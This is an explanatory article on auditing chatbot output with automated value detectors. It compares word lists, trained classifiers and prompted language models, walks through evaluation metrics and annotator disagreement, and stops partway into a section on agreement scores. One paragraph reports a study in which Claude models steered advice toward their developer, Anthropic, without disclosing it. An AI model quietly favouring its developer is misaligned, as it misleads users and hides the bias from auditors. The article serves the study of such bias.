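# Automated value detection in text as a way of auditing AI outputs

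## What value detectors measure and what an audit asks of them

A value detector is a program that reads a text and marks which moral concerns or human values it expresses, such as care, fairness, tradition or security. Some detectors look for words on a list, some are classifiers trained on texts that people labelled, and the newest are language models that follow a written instruction. Social scientists built the first detectors to study tweets, news reports and political arguments. AI developers and researchers now also run detectors on chatbot output. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) call this use value auditing, a lightweight check on which values a model's text tends to foreground or suppress.

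Suppose someone with a steady job asks a chatbot whether to accept an offer from a start-up. The chatbot replies: "Your current salary is reliable, and with a baby due in March that counts for a lot. But you say you want to build something of your own. Talk it through with your partner, and ask the start-up whether you could begin part-time." A detector might mark security, for the reliable salary, and self-direction, for the wish to build something. Benevolence, meaning concern for the people close to one, is also plausible because of the baby and the partner, though a strict reader could object that the reply only mentions them. A detector with a different list of values might mark care, or find no value at all.

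### Fixed lists and open ones

Most detectors take their labels from one of two psychological theories. Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed from 2004 on, holds that moral judgement grows out of a handful of intuitions that people in very different cultures share. It describes what people moralise about and takes no position on whether they are right to. The usual list has five foundations, and some researchers add liberty as a sixth. A sentence about work can appeal to any of them:

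- Care: "Nobody should have to work through an illness like that."
- Fairness: "She did the same job for half the pay."
- Loyalty: "You don't walk out on your team in the middle of a crisis."
- Authority: "He is your supervisor, and you owe him some respect."
- Sanctity (also called purity): "Some jobs leave you feeling unclean, whatever they pay."
- Liberty: "What I do after six o'clock is none of my employer's business."

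The fairness example describes unfair treatment, but a detector that looks for moral relevance still marks it, because the sentence makes sense as a complaint only to someone who cares about fairness. In 2023 a team that included Haidt and Graham split the fairness foundation into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to merit). Labelled data lag behind this change. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 16 labelled datasets for morals and values, uses the older five foundations and has liberty labels in only two datasets.

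The other theory covers more than morality. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations and guide people's choices, and it distinguishes ten by the motive behind each. Self-direction is independent thought and action, stimulation is novelty and challenge, and hedonism is pleasure. Achievement is success by social standards, and power is status and control. Security is safety and stability, conformity is restraining impulses that would upset others or break norms, and tradition is respect for inherited customs. Benevolence is care for the people one deals with often, and universalism extends that care to all people and to nature.

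This list is distinctive because Schwartz arranges its ten values in a circle, roughly in the order just given, with universalism next to self-direction to close the circle. Neighbouring values are compatible. Achievement sits beside power, for example, because someone who pursues personal success also tends to gain standing over others. Values far apart on the circle conflict. Achievement conflicts with benevolence because seeking success for oneself gets in the way of helping others, and stimulation conflicts with tradition because a taste for novelty undermines the customs that tradition protects. Two axes summarise the circle. One runs from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence), and the other from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Hedonism shares elements of both openness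 to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations.

The circle is continuous, so the borders between values are a matter of convenience, as Schwartz acknowledged in 1992. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same circle into 19 narrower values and separates personal security from societal security. In a study it cites of Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for the stability of society strongly predicted a belief that immigration does harm, but concern for one's own safety did not. A detector with ten labels doesn't separate the two, so it gives the career reply, which is about a family's income, the same label as a speech about border control.

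An audit can also use the geometry to grade mistakes by how far apart the confused values are on the circle. Confusing tradition with conformity, which is close to it, is a small error, but confusing it with stimulation reverses the finding.

Open-ended extraction identifies values without a predefined list. In *Values in the Wild*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model to name whatever values the assistant showed, in one to four words each. The model's answers yielded 3,307 labels, which were then sorted into groups. By comparison, Schwartz's lists have 10 or 19 values, and an older list by the psychologist Milton Rokeach has 36. The labels included "healthy boundaries" and also "historical accuracy", which belongs to a kind of value, concerning knowledge and reasoning, that few of the human frameworks Huang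 and colleagues examined covered.

Labeling values without a fixed list gives untidy results. "Clarity" and "clear communication" are separate entries among users' ten most common values, and three quarters of the assistant's labels each occur less than 0.04% of the time. It is also hard to tell what the detector has missed, because nobody has specified what it should look for. Huang and colleagues doubt that scores from human value questionnaires mean much for a language model. This is a serious objection to giving a model such a questionnaire, but a weaker one to using Schwartz's categories to sort what a model writes. Their own results give some support to such sorting, because every value on the Schwartz and Rokeach lists seemed to have some equivalent among the labels they found. A fixed list suits an audit that compares models with each other or with people, while open labeling is more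 useful when the auditor does not yet know what to expect.

### Four things a label can mean

Once a detector has marked the career reply for security, a reader can take the mark in at least four ways.

When a detector labels a reply "security", the label may mean only that the reply mentions security, as "some people pick a job for its pension" does. It may also mean that the reply expresses security by treating it as a reason, as in saying that the salary "counts for a lot". A text can express a value without naming it. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a user complains that their role at work does not suit them, and an assistant that suggests reshaping the role shows that it puts weight on personal agency.

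To endorse a value, a text must also favor it. A news report that quotes a minister's appeal to tradition expresses tradition without endorsing it. The career reply expresses both security and self-direction, but it is hard to say which it endorses, because beginning part-time avoids choosing between them. On the last reading, the label describes the system rather than the text. It means that the system acts on security whenever it has room to choose, and would steer the next thousand people towards safe jobs too.

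A detector has only the text to work from. A word search will find many of the values a text mentions. Most detectors are meant to identify the values a text expresses, which takes interpretation, but a person can check the result by reading the same text.

A detector can also identify whether a text endorses a value, provided it tests for this separately from whether the value is present. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs in text, offers a usable definition, under which a text takes a stance when a human reader who knows the context would infer that it expresses support. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) use one prompt to find which Schwartz values are present in a piece of advice and another to decide whether the advice encourages each of them (+1), discourages it (−1) or discusses it neutrally (0). For some of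 their measures, however, they merge "neutral" with "absent", so those measures can't distinguish a reply that weighs tradition carefully but neutrally from one that never addresses it.

Some detectors also report whether a value is "attained" or "constrained". *Human Value Classification with pyvalues* (GESIS Methods Hub, 2026), a tutorial for social scientists, explains that these labels record whether the text describes a situation that fulfils the value or one that works against it. They are easy to misread as showing whether the writer endorses the value. For example, "The flood closed the only hospital" constrains security, but it doesn't suggest that its author opposes security.

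A detector cannot determine from one reply whether a system acts on a value. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes a test similar to the career example. A user who is considering a less interesting job at another company asks for research papers on how much interesting work matters. The researchers varied the companies named and measured how strongly the answers backed interesting work as a factor. The results resembled those of their investment questions, where Claude models favoured Anthropic, their developer, and GPT models showed no lean. Most of the models never mentioned a bias, either in the answer or in the summary of their reasoning. A detector given any one of these answers would find remarks about fulfilling work and might reasonably mark self-direction. Detecting the preference for a company requires comparing many answers to each version of the question.

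The values detected in a text can also differ from its author's when the author is human. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), a study of value detection in political texts, warns that readers can mistake value labels for claims about politicians or communities, and advises against using the labels to profile individuals.

### Measuring how often a detector is right

A reply can express several values or none, so value detection is normally multi-label classification, in which the detector can assign any number of categories to a text, including zero. Chen and colleagues contrast this with multiclass classification, which assigns exactly one category. A multi-label detector in effect makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each value, and it can detect some values well and others poorly.

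In a hypothetical set of 1,000 chatbot replies, annotators (people who label texts by hand) find the value of security in 100. This proportion is not unusual.

| | Detector marks security | Detector does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find security | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| People do not | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of marked texts that have the value, here 80 of 170, or 0.47. Recall is the share of texts with the value that the detector marks, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. The false negative rate is the share of those texts that it misses, the remaining 20%. The false positive rate is the share of texts without the value that it marks, here 90 of 900, or 10%.

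F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either of them is low. Here it is 0.59. Balanced accuracy averages the detector's success rates on texts with the value (80%) and texts without it (90%), which gives 0.85. Plain accuracy, the share of all 1,000 decisions that are right, is 89%, slightly below the 90% that a program would score by never marking the value.

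So the same detector scores 0.59 on F1 and 0.85 on balanced accuracy. F1 also depends on how common the value is. If half of the replies expressed security and both error rates stayed the same, precision would rise to 0.89 and F1 to 0.84, although the detector had not improved. Balanced accuracy would stay at 0.85. An F1 score from a collection full of moral argument is therefore a poor guide to performance on everyday chat, where most values are rare.

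Reports usually average F1 over all the values on the list, and this figure, called macro-F1, also needs a baseline for comparison. The GESIS tutorial includes a simple one, a "classifier" that marks every value in every text. On 1,576 short arguments, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.35, while a dictionary of value words reached 0.30. The baseline has perfect recall but can't tell one text from another, so its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing. Macro-F1 also doesn't show how the dictionary performed on individual values. When it marked security, it was right 81% of the time, but it found only 18% of the arguments in which people had seen security.

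Many detectors first produce a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to set the threshold a score must reach to count as a yes. A lower threshold finds more true cases but also lets in more false ones. The choice of threshold can matter as much as the model. Yeste and Rosso worked with 74,000 English sentences labelled for the 19 Schwartz values, which can be grouped coarsely by social or personal focus. When they tuned the threshold for telling these two groups apart, macro-F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.57.

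### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with choosing value labels, which should follow from the question the audit is meant to answer. An auditor who suspects that a chatbot talks people out of risky choices needs labels for security and stimulation, and needs to know whether the replies encourage those values.

The auditor also has to choose which texts to analyse. Huang and colleagues removed conversations that were mainly about facts and kept the 44% that called for judgement, so their percentages describe only those conversations, not everything that people ask Claude. The auditor must then decide how much text to classify at a time. According to the GESIS tutorial, detectors generally take a sentence or two, so longer documents have to be split up and the results combined.

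To check a detector, people label a sample of the texts it has labeled, ideally without seeing its answers. The texts should be of the same kind as those in the audit, and the comparison should report the false positive and false negative rates for each value. Annotators often disagree about values, so the "correct" labels are a compromise among several people's judgments.

The tutorial's output shows how much the results depend on the counting method. With the same dictionary and the same set of arguments, self-direction has an average score of 23% across the documents. The figure is 27% when counting the documents in which at least a tenth of the sentences contain the value, and 43% when counting only each document's top value. Benevolence scores 17% and 20% by the first two methods but less than 6% by the third. Much of self-direction's jump to 43% occurs because the software breaks ties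 in a fixed order, with self-direction first.

A count of detected values means little until the auditor compares it with counts from another model, an earlier version of the same model, or people's answers to the same questions. The questions have to match because a chatbot that gets more requests about mortgages will mention security more often, regardless of what its developers did.

People could do all of this by hand, and probably should for a few hundred texts. But at a minute per conversation, one reader would need more than 5,000 hours to get through the 308,210 that Huang and colleagues kept, and would have to start again for the next model. They also give privacy as a reason for using a language model, since their method let them count values in users' conversations without any person reading them.

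## How word lists, trained classifiers and prompted language models detect values

Suppose a chatbot tells a tired nurse, "It is not your duty to cover every shift, and your family needs you at home." Most readers would say this sentence expresses care, and some would add loyalty to the family. It also concerns authority, because it rejects a claim that an employer might make. On Schwartz's refined list of values, the closest labels are benevolence towards close ones and conformity to rules, with conformity marked "constrained" rather than "attained". Word lists, trained classifiers and prompted language models assign such labels in different ways and make different mistakes.

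### Counting words

The oldest value detectors count words. For the Moral Foundations Dictionary of 2009, experts chose about 32 words for each of the five foundations. A later version, MFD 2.0, drew on essays by more than 1,000 people in 58 countries, according to Chen and colleagues. The usual score for a foundation is the share of a text's words that are on its list:

score = words on the foundation's list ÷ all words in the text

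The nurse's sentence has 16 words. In the core vocabulary that the main dictionaries share, "duty" is an authority word and "family" is a loyalty word, so authority and loyalty each score 1/16, or about 0.06. Care scores zero because the sentence contains no care words.

The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD) of 2021 has weights instead of yes-or-no membership. Hundreds of crowd workers highlighted passages in about 1,000 news articles that they thought expressed a foundation. The dictionary's 3,270 words each have a weight for every foundation, which reflects how often the word turned up in passages that people had highlighted for it. The score averages over the words that the dictionary recognises:

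score = sum of the recognised words' weights ÷ number of recognised words

If "duty" had a weight of 0.30 for authority and 0.20 for loyalty, and "family" had 0.10 and 0.30 (invented figures), the sentence would score 0.20 on authority and 0.25 on loyalty. Ten more neutral words would cut the simple score from 0.06 to 0.04 but leave the weighted average unchanged, because only the simple score is divided by the total number of words. A recognised word can add a little to every foundation, so an eMFD score above zero means little unless compared with the scores of other texts.

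Neither formula takes account of word order. Removing "not" from the nurse's sentence reverses its advice about duty but barely changes its authority score. The ironic remark "Sure, this company is one big happy family" still counts towards loyalty. "Go home, your little boy has a fever" scores zero on care because it contains none of the core care words. Longer lists catch more such cases but also include words with other uses. "Disease" is a sanctity word because disgust at contamination belongs to that foundation, so a leaflet about flu jabs can be scored as moral talk about purity.

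To check how useful individual words are, Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that weights each word in MFD 2.0 by how well it predicts people's labels on tweets, news and Reddit comments. "Sacred" strongly raised the estimate for sanctity, but "disease" and several swear words lowered it, although the dictionary lists them all under sanctity. For fairness, "steal" had a positive weight (1.40) but "stealing" had a negative one (−0.29). No difference in meaning explains this, so some of the weights probably reflect chance patterns in the collected texts.

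Word counts work well when a value has its own vocabulary. Chen and colleagues compared detectors on 2,436 paragraphs from ethnographies. They used AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random text with the value higher than a random text without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). For family obligations, a word-count method reached 0.89 and a prompted language model reached 0.84.

### Training a classifier

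A trained classifier starts from a pretrained encoder, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of ordinary text to turn a sentence into a list of numbers. Microsoft's DeBERTa-base encoder produces 768 of them. The encoder processes the words together, so "your duty" and "not your duty" give different numbers.

On top of the encoder, the classifier has one output per value:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

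Here h is the encoder's list of numbers, and w and b are the weights that the classifier learns for one value. σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. The outputs for different values don't have to add up to 1, so a sentence can score high on several values or on none.

During training, each value contributes its own error, or loss:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 if people found the value in the sentence and 0 if not. When y is 1, the loss is 0.11 if the classifier gives the value a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1. Training adjusts the weights, including the encoder's, to reduce the total loss across all values and sentences.

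A threshold then turns the outputs into labels. Suppose the classifier gives the nurse's sentence 0.34 for benevolence and 0.22 for conformity. A threshold of 0.5 produces no label, 0.3 produces benevolence, and 0.2 produces both but also causes more false alarms in other sentences. A threshold of 0.5 works badly for rare values, because a classifier trained on data where one sentence in 400 expresses humility gives humility a low probability nearly everywhere, even where it is present.

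### The ValueEval competitions

Two public competitions, both named ValueEval, show how this approach performed before prompting became common. *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023) describes the first, which drew 39 teams. The data were 9,324 short arguments from six sources, including debate websites, newspaper editorials and a religious text. Each argument had a conclusion, a stance for or against it, and a premise. Crowd workers labelled the arguments, and teams had to identify which of 20 value categories each premise relied on.

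The winning team averaged the outputs of 12 classifiers and reached an F1 of 0.56. The runner-up scored 0.55 using a single large DeBERTa model with a threshold of 0.2 for every category. Adding 100 arguments to the model's training data had raised its score from 0.53 to 0.55. Scores varied much more between values than between the leading teams. The best F1 for protecting nature was 0.87, while no team scored above 0.39 for stimulation, hedonism, humility or face (keeping up one's public image).

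The next edition moved from arguments to single sentences. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), the organisers' page, describes about 3,000 texts in which each sentence is labelled for the 19 refined Schwartz values. For each value, systems had to output one score for the sentence attaining it and another for the sentence constraining it. The value counted as present if the two scores added up to at least 0.5. For the nurse's sentence, a system might score conformity to rules at 0.1 for attained and 0.5 for constrained. The scores add up to 0.6, so the value counts as present, and it counts as constrained because that score is higher.

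The best F1 was 0.39 for finding values in a sentence and 0.83 for deciding whether a value was attained or constrained. The tasks differ in kind, because the second covers only values that people had already found in the sentence and has two possible answers. A standard baseline classifier scored 0.24 on the first task and 0.81 on the second.

The F1 scores of 0.56 in 2023 and 0.39 in 2024 come from different kinds of text, so the fall doesn't mean that detectors got worse. About nine in ten of the main 2023 arguments had more than one value, whereas half of the 2024 sentences had none and only 6% had more than one. F1 tends to be lower when values are rare, and a single sentence also gives a classifier less information than a premise with its conclusion.

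### What the 2026 studies found

Yeste and Rosso (2026), who had taken part in the 2024 competition, reused its data in *Human Values in a Single Sentence* to find out which design choices help. They used the English version, most of it machine-translated. They first trained DeBERTa-base to detect only whether a sentence expresses any value. It reached an F1 of 0.73, but a program that labeled every sentence as expressing a value would score 0.67, because 51% of the test sentences do.

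Naming the value is much harder. With a threshold of 0.5, the same encoder had a macro-F1 of 0.282 over the 19 values. Lowering the threshold to about 0.3, which Yeste and Rosso chose on a separate set of sentences, raised this to 0.315 without retraining. RoBERTa, another encoder, gained even more, from 0.267 to 0.309. Adding word-list scores, topics or the two preceding sentences improved the result by 0.005 at most, and each made it worse in at least one of three training runs. Averaging three classifiers gave the best score, 0.332. The top 2024 entry scored 0.39 with a much larger multilingual encoder, while they kept to models that fit on a consumer graphics card.

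The same classifier can be useful for one value and nearly useless for another. Protecting nature appears in 2% of sentences and had the highest F1, 0.58. Tradition is rarer and came second with 0.47. Both have distinctive vocabularies, such as climate and conservation for nature, and religion and heritage for tradition. Freedom of action is more common, at 3.5%, but scored only 0.22, probably because people express it in so many ways. Humility had only 107 labelled examples in the training data and scored 0.02. More examples would probably help with humility, but may help less with freedom of action.

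Some of the errors are confusions between values that are relatively close on Schwartz's circle. After adjusting for how common each value is, the ten pairs that the best system confused most were 3.3 steps apart on average, compared with 5.0 by chance. The pattern is weak across all pairs, but it means some mistakes are less serious than the F1 score indicates.

**Hierarchies.** It seems sensible to ask an easy question before a hard one. A detector could first check whether a sentence expresses any value, or any value in a broad group such as openness to change, and look for specific values only if the answer is yes. In a separate study of such gates, Yeste and Rosso explain why they disappoint. A gate can't recover a value that the detector behind it misses, but it can block one that the detector would have found:

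recall with gate = recall without gate × share of those correct detections that the gate lets through

If a detector finds 60% of the sentences about tradition and the gate passes 80% of those, recall drops to 48%. A second gate would lower it further. Gates also remove false alarms, but not enough to make up for the lost recall. In a comparison with matched inputs, Yeste and Rosso got 0.316 without a gate and 0.302 with one.

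Gates can also look better than they are. The score for telling apart two broad groups of values, growth and self-protection, rose from 0.58 to 0.77 on sentences that had passed a gate. But the gate had removed most of the easy sentences without values, so the two scores came from different sets of sentences. On the full test set, the score was 0.58 with or without the gate. Yeste and Rosso tested only gates that give a yes or no, not gates that pass on a probability. Threshold tuning can also lower scores. For openness to change against conservation, it lowered the baseline's score from 0.42 to 0.38, apparently because openness was too rare to tune on reliably.

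**Context.** The nurse's sentence would be easier to label if the detector also had the nurse's question. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* tested this idea on the 2024 data. Every system labelled the same sentences, either alone, with up to two sentences on each side, or with the surrounding document. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Model | Sentence alone | Neighbouring sentences | Document |
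|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base (trained) | 0.260 | 0.280 | 0.285 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large (trained) | 0.242 | 0.207 | 0.280 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters (prompted) | 0.198 | 0.194 | 0.181 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion (prompted) | 0.215 | 0.193 | 0.171 |
| Mistral Large, 123 billion (prompted) | 0.208 | 0.216 | 0.202 |

Both trained classifiers did better when given the whole document as context, but the larger one did worse when given a few neighbouring sentences. All three prompted models did worse with the document than with the sentence alone. A document contains values that the target sentence does not express, and a classifier can learn from examples how far to ignore them, but the prompted models had no examples. They also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

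Even trained classifiers benefit less from context than they appear to. DeBERTa-base with a tuned threshold had reached 0.315 on the same test sentences without context, higher than any score in the table. How a classifier is trained seems to matter at least as much as how much text it is given.

Short explanations of the values helped more consistently. The researchers wrote 58 notes with definitions and contrasts, such as how personal security differs from societal security, and added the two most similar notes to each input. Scores rose by 0.013 to 0.030 for every model and every amount of context. They then repeated part of the experiment with two random notes instead. With documents as input, random notes barely changed Gemma's score (0.181 to 0.182), while relevant ones raised it to 0.202. DeBERTa-v3-base improved from 0.285 to 0.311 with random notes and to 0.314 with relevant ones,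 so most of its gain came from having descriptions of values in its training inputs, whether or not they were relevant.

Adding notes can also cause errors. In one article, a minister argued that keeping up living standards requires immigration. DeBERTa first labelled this as caring, then correctly as societal security when given the article and notes on that value. Another sentence in the same article conceded that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. For that sentence, the notes led DeBERTa to add societal security, which the human labels did not include.

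### Prompting a language model

A prompted language model needs no labelled training data. The user gives it the text and an instruction that names the values and specifies the form of the answer. The prompt that Chen and colleagues recommend has the model write 1 or 0 beside each of five foundations, which are named in pairs such as Authority/Subversion. For the nurse's sentence, it might return 1 for care, loyalty and authority and 0 for the other two. Authority would get a 1 even though the sentence rejects a duty, because subversion belongs to the same pair.

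A yes or no can hide a close call, but many models also give access to the probabilities behind their words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. At the point where it writes the digit for sanctity, say, the detector can compare the two candidates:

P(value present) = P("1") ÷ [P("1") + P("0")]

In an example from Chen and colleagues, "1" has a probability of about 0.70 and "0" about 0.30, so the score is 0.70. If the digit the model didn't choose is missing from the 20 most likely tokens, they treat the answer as certain. Users can set a threshold on the score, as they would with a classifier's output. The score may differ from the probability that people would find the value in the text, and only a comparison with human labels can show by how much. Some services don't provide usable probabilities.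 DeepSeek's returned the same placeholder for every token, so the researchers had only the 1s and 0s.

The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how well a model detects values. Yeste and Rosso tested four prompt styles, without examples, on four small open models. The macro-F1 of Ministral 8B ranged from 0.087 to 0.177 depending on the style, while Gemma 2 9B stayed between 0.176 and 0.215. Including a one-line definition of each value helped three of the four models. Adding 20 labelled examples and a gate brought Gemma to 0.238 on the test set, well below the 0.320 of their best single DeBERTa classifier.

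### One label at a time or all at once

Chen and colleagues view prompting more favourably in *MoVa*. Its 16 datasets consist of 13 collections of labelled texts and three psychological questionnaires. They cover moral foundations, Schwartz values and two other theories. Morality-as-Cooperation derives morality from seven problems of living together, such as dividing resources and respecting property. Common Morality consists of ten rules, such as "do not deceive". Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model.

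Earlier researchers had usually asked a language model about each value in a separate yes-or-no query, such as whether a text expresses care, then whether it expresses fairness. Chen and colleagues put all the values into one query. They developed this prompt on 34,987 tweets, 34,262 news passages and 17,886 Reddit comments with moral foundation labels. On the Reddit comments, F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. The gains across the five foundations ranged from 0.03 to 0.25. Another table lists the scores for separate queries as 0.17 for authority and 0.26 for sanctity, which would halve the gain for sanctity to a still substantial 0.12.

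Chen and colleagues explain the improvement by analogy with a classifier chain, an established method for multi-label problems. A chain handles the labels in order, and each decision can draw on the decisions before it:

ŷₗ = hₗ(x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₗ₋₁)

Here x is the text, hₗ is the classifier for label number l, and each ŷ is a predicted label. With separate queries, the model would assess authority in the nurse's sentence from the text alone, while in a chain it would also receive the predictions that the sentence involves care and loyalty. A language model that answers all the questions in one reply works similarly, because each digit it writes becomes part of the input for the next.

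To test the explanation, they added the predicted labels for the other four foundations to each separate query. F1 rose by 0.09 to 0.29 over the plain separate queries, about as much as with the single query. This is good evidence because the two original prompts also differ in ways other than the number of labels. For example, only the single query describes the text as "morality-related". However, the experiment isn't a pure classifier chain, since the extra labels came from the single-query prompt, and knowing all five names may itself help a model distinguish the foundations. The foundations are also only weakly correlated in the human labels (0.12 to 0.24).

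A model that labels all values at once may assign one value partly because it associates it with another. An audit of how often a chatbot combines care with loyalty could then partly measure that association.

More elaborate prompts didn't improve detection of the moral foundations. Adding definitions, examples and lists of moral words made no significant difference, and having the model write its reasoning before the labels made the results significantly worse. Small changes in wording moved AUC by no more than 0.01. By contrast, wording had large effects with small models and 19 Schwartz values, which suggests that prompts need more care when the model is weaker or the list of values is longer and less familiar.

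### Familiar text, unseen text and other theories

Mformer, an earlier set of classifiers trained on the same kinds of tweets, news and Reddit comments, still scored higher than the prompt on held-out texts from those three collections. But when Chen and colleagues compared the methods on four collections of new kinds of text, the prompt scored highest in 12 of the 20 combinations of foundation and dataset. Its weakest results were on longer arguments, where Mformer was slightly ahead for loyalty (0.85 against 0.83) and sanctity (0.83 against 0.82).

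When GPT-4o-mini was trained on only 50 or 300 labelled examples, it often did worse on new kinds of text than with the prompt alone. With 30,000 examples it usually beat Mformer, but it still didn't consistently beat the version given only the prompt. Training a model on one group's labels for tweets can weaken its general ability to recognise moral language.

This helps to reconcile *MoVa* with the 2026 studies. Yeste and Rosso trained and tested their classifiers on sentences from the same collection, which gave them an advantage over the open models in the comparison, which had little or no such training. A classifier trained on news articles would not have this advantage in an audit of chatbot replies.

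The prompt also worked for values outside the original five foundations. For liberty, it made one mistake on a set of short moral scenarios (F1 0.97). On a larger collection of moral rules of thumb, it did better than individual annotators and about as well as classifiers trained for that collection.

Results on the other theories were more mixed:

- **Schwartz values in arguments.** The prompt reached a macro-F1 of 0.44 on American arguments and beat an older trained classifier. The best teams in the 2023 competition had scored about 0.55 on an enlarged version of this dataset, though on different test arguments, so the older classifier was not a demanding rival.
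- **Schwartz values in chatbot answers.** Trained models were more accurate on answers like those they had learned from. On a different set of answers, the prompt led with 87% accuracy.
- **Common Morality.** F1 for the ten rules ranged from 0.41 to 0.95 with GPT-4o-mini, and it was no lower in morally ambiguous situations than in clear ones.
- **Morality-as-Cooperation.** Most categories occurred in fewer than 5% of the texts. The researchers therefore marked only the 5% of texts with the highest probabilities in each category. Here definitions did help, and the prompt that included them was best in four of the seven categories.

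"Unseen" here means that the researchers did not use a collection to design the prompt or train a classifier. The collections are public, so the language models' training data may still include them. Chen and colleagues suggest that definitions may have mattered more for Morality-as-Cooperation because the models' training data contained less material about it.

The prompt found the intended value in every questionnaire item, but it also marked at least one extra value in 17 of the 40 items in Schwartz's questionnaire. For example, it marked an item about being curious and interested in things as stimulation as well as self-direction. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that such items measure more than one value. It could equally mean that the detector assigns labels too readily, and the questionnaire results can't show which explanation is right.

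### Cost and inspection

Having people choose or highlight the words for a word list is the expensive part, and the finished list runs on any laptop at almost no cost. Anyone can check a score, because the program can show exactly which words produced it. If a text was wrongly marked for authority because it contained "duty", the reader can remove that word from the list and count again, but it is harder to find what the list missed.

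A trained classifier needs labelled text, which is usually its most demanding requirement. Yeste and Rosso had almost 45,000 training sentences, but training needed only a single graphics card and under 8 GB of memory. Their three-classifier ensemble took three times as much computation to run and scored 0.012 higher than its best member. The user can see the probability for each value, change the threshold and, with a saved copy of the classifier, reproduce every result years later. But the 768 numbers and the weights used to calculate each probability don't give a reason that a person can read.

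A user can start with a prompted model without labelled data, but still needs some human labels to check the results and pays for every text. The cost table in *MoVa* implies about seven cents per thousand short texts for GPT-4o-mini at 2025 prices, or roughly $20 for 300,000. Long conversations and stronger models cost more. Separate queries for each of five foundations would cost several times as much as a single query covering all five, because every query repeats the text. Running a very large open model oneself requires powerful hardware. The study with Mistral Large used data-centre graphics cards with 80 GB of memory each.

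Prompts are written in plain language, so a critic can object to how one defines a value such as loyalty without knowing any programming. The model's decisions are harder to inspect, because the reason it gives for a label may not describe what produced the label. Asking for reasons also lowered accuracy in *MoVa*. Five repeated runs in *MoVa* gave almost identical scores, but a company can change or withdraw a hosted model, and then nobody can reproduce the audit with the same detector.

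An auditor can test any of these detectors by making small edits to a text, such as deleting "not" from the nurse's sentence or replacing "family" with "kids", and seeing which labels change. The results are predictable only for a word list, so an auditor testing a classifier or a language model would need to try many such edits on the kind of text the audit covers.

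## Why annotators disagree about values and what that does to the labels

Accuracy scores for value detectors measure how well a detector's labels match people's labels, and people often disagree about values. Suppose three annotators read the reply to the tired nurse, "It is not your duty to cover every shift, and your family needs you at home." The first marks only care. The second marks care and loyalty, because the reply mentions family. The third marks both and adds authority, because the reply rejects a duty. A detector that marks all three foundations makes no mistakes if a label needs only one annotator, one mistake if it needs two, and two mistakes if it needs all three.

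### How people labelled the three main corpora

Much research on detecting moral foundations relies on three collections of English texts: tweets, news passages and Reddit comments. Chen and colleagues developed their *MoVa* prompt on the same three.

In 2020, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues published the *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, a set of 35,108 tweets on seven topics, such as Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US presidential election and Hurricane Sandy. The annotators were undergraduates at the University of Southern California who attended repeated training sessions. Early on they discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed labels, then worked independently. At least three of them labeled each tweet. They could choose from ten categories, a virtue and a vice for each of five moral foundations (care and harm, for example), or mark the tweet as non-moral. The corpus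 paper lists 13 annotators, but Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) count 23 in *Learning Moral Diversity*, which reuses the data.

Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) used a similar procedure for *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, which has 16,123 comments from 12 forums. They trained 27 undergraduates for two months and kept five, based partly on their commitment and partly on how well their labels agreed with other people's. At least three of the five read each comment. The labels split fairness into equality and proportionality. Another label, "thin morality", covers moral judgements that don't clearly belong to any foundation.

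The news corpus, also the source of the eMFD word list, came from a different kind of task. According to *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman, 2023), 557 crowd workers with only a short online introduction each received 15 random articles and highlighted every passage that expressed a given foundation. This design assumes that moral reactions are quick intuitions, which long training might distort.

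The three corpora define the moral foundations in nearly the same way, according to *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023). However, they differ in how many annotators read each text. The totals in Skorski and Landowska's *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) work out to an average of 3.8 annotators per tweet, 3.4 per Reddit comment and 1.3 per news passage. At least two thirds of the news passages must therefore have had only one annotator.

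Neither group of students resembled the general population. Of the 13 people listed for the Twitter corpus, ten called themselves liberal to some degree and two called themselves conservative. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for care and 1.46 for purity, the corpus's name for sanctity. The Reddit annotators were also more liberal than the average American, and came from richer families. The news project recruited a crowd that roughly matched the US population by gender and party, though it leaned slightly left.

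### What agreement scores measure

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of decisions on which two annotators give the same answer. Studies of these corpora often convert it into a score called PABAK (prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa):

PABAK = 2 × raw agreement − 1

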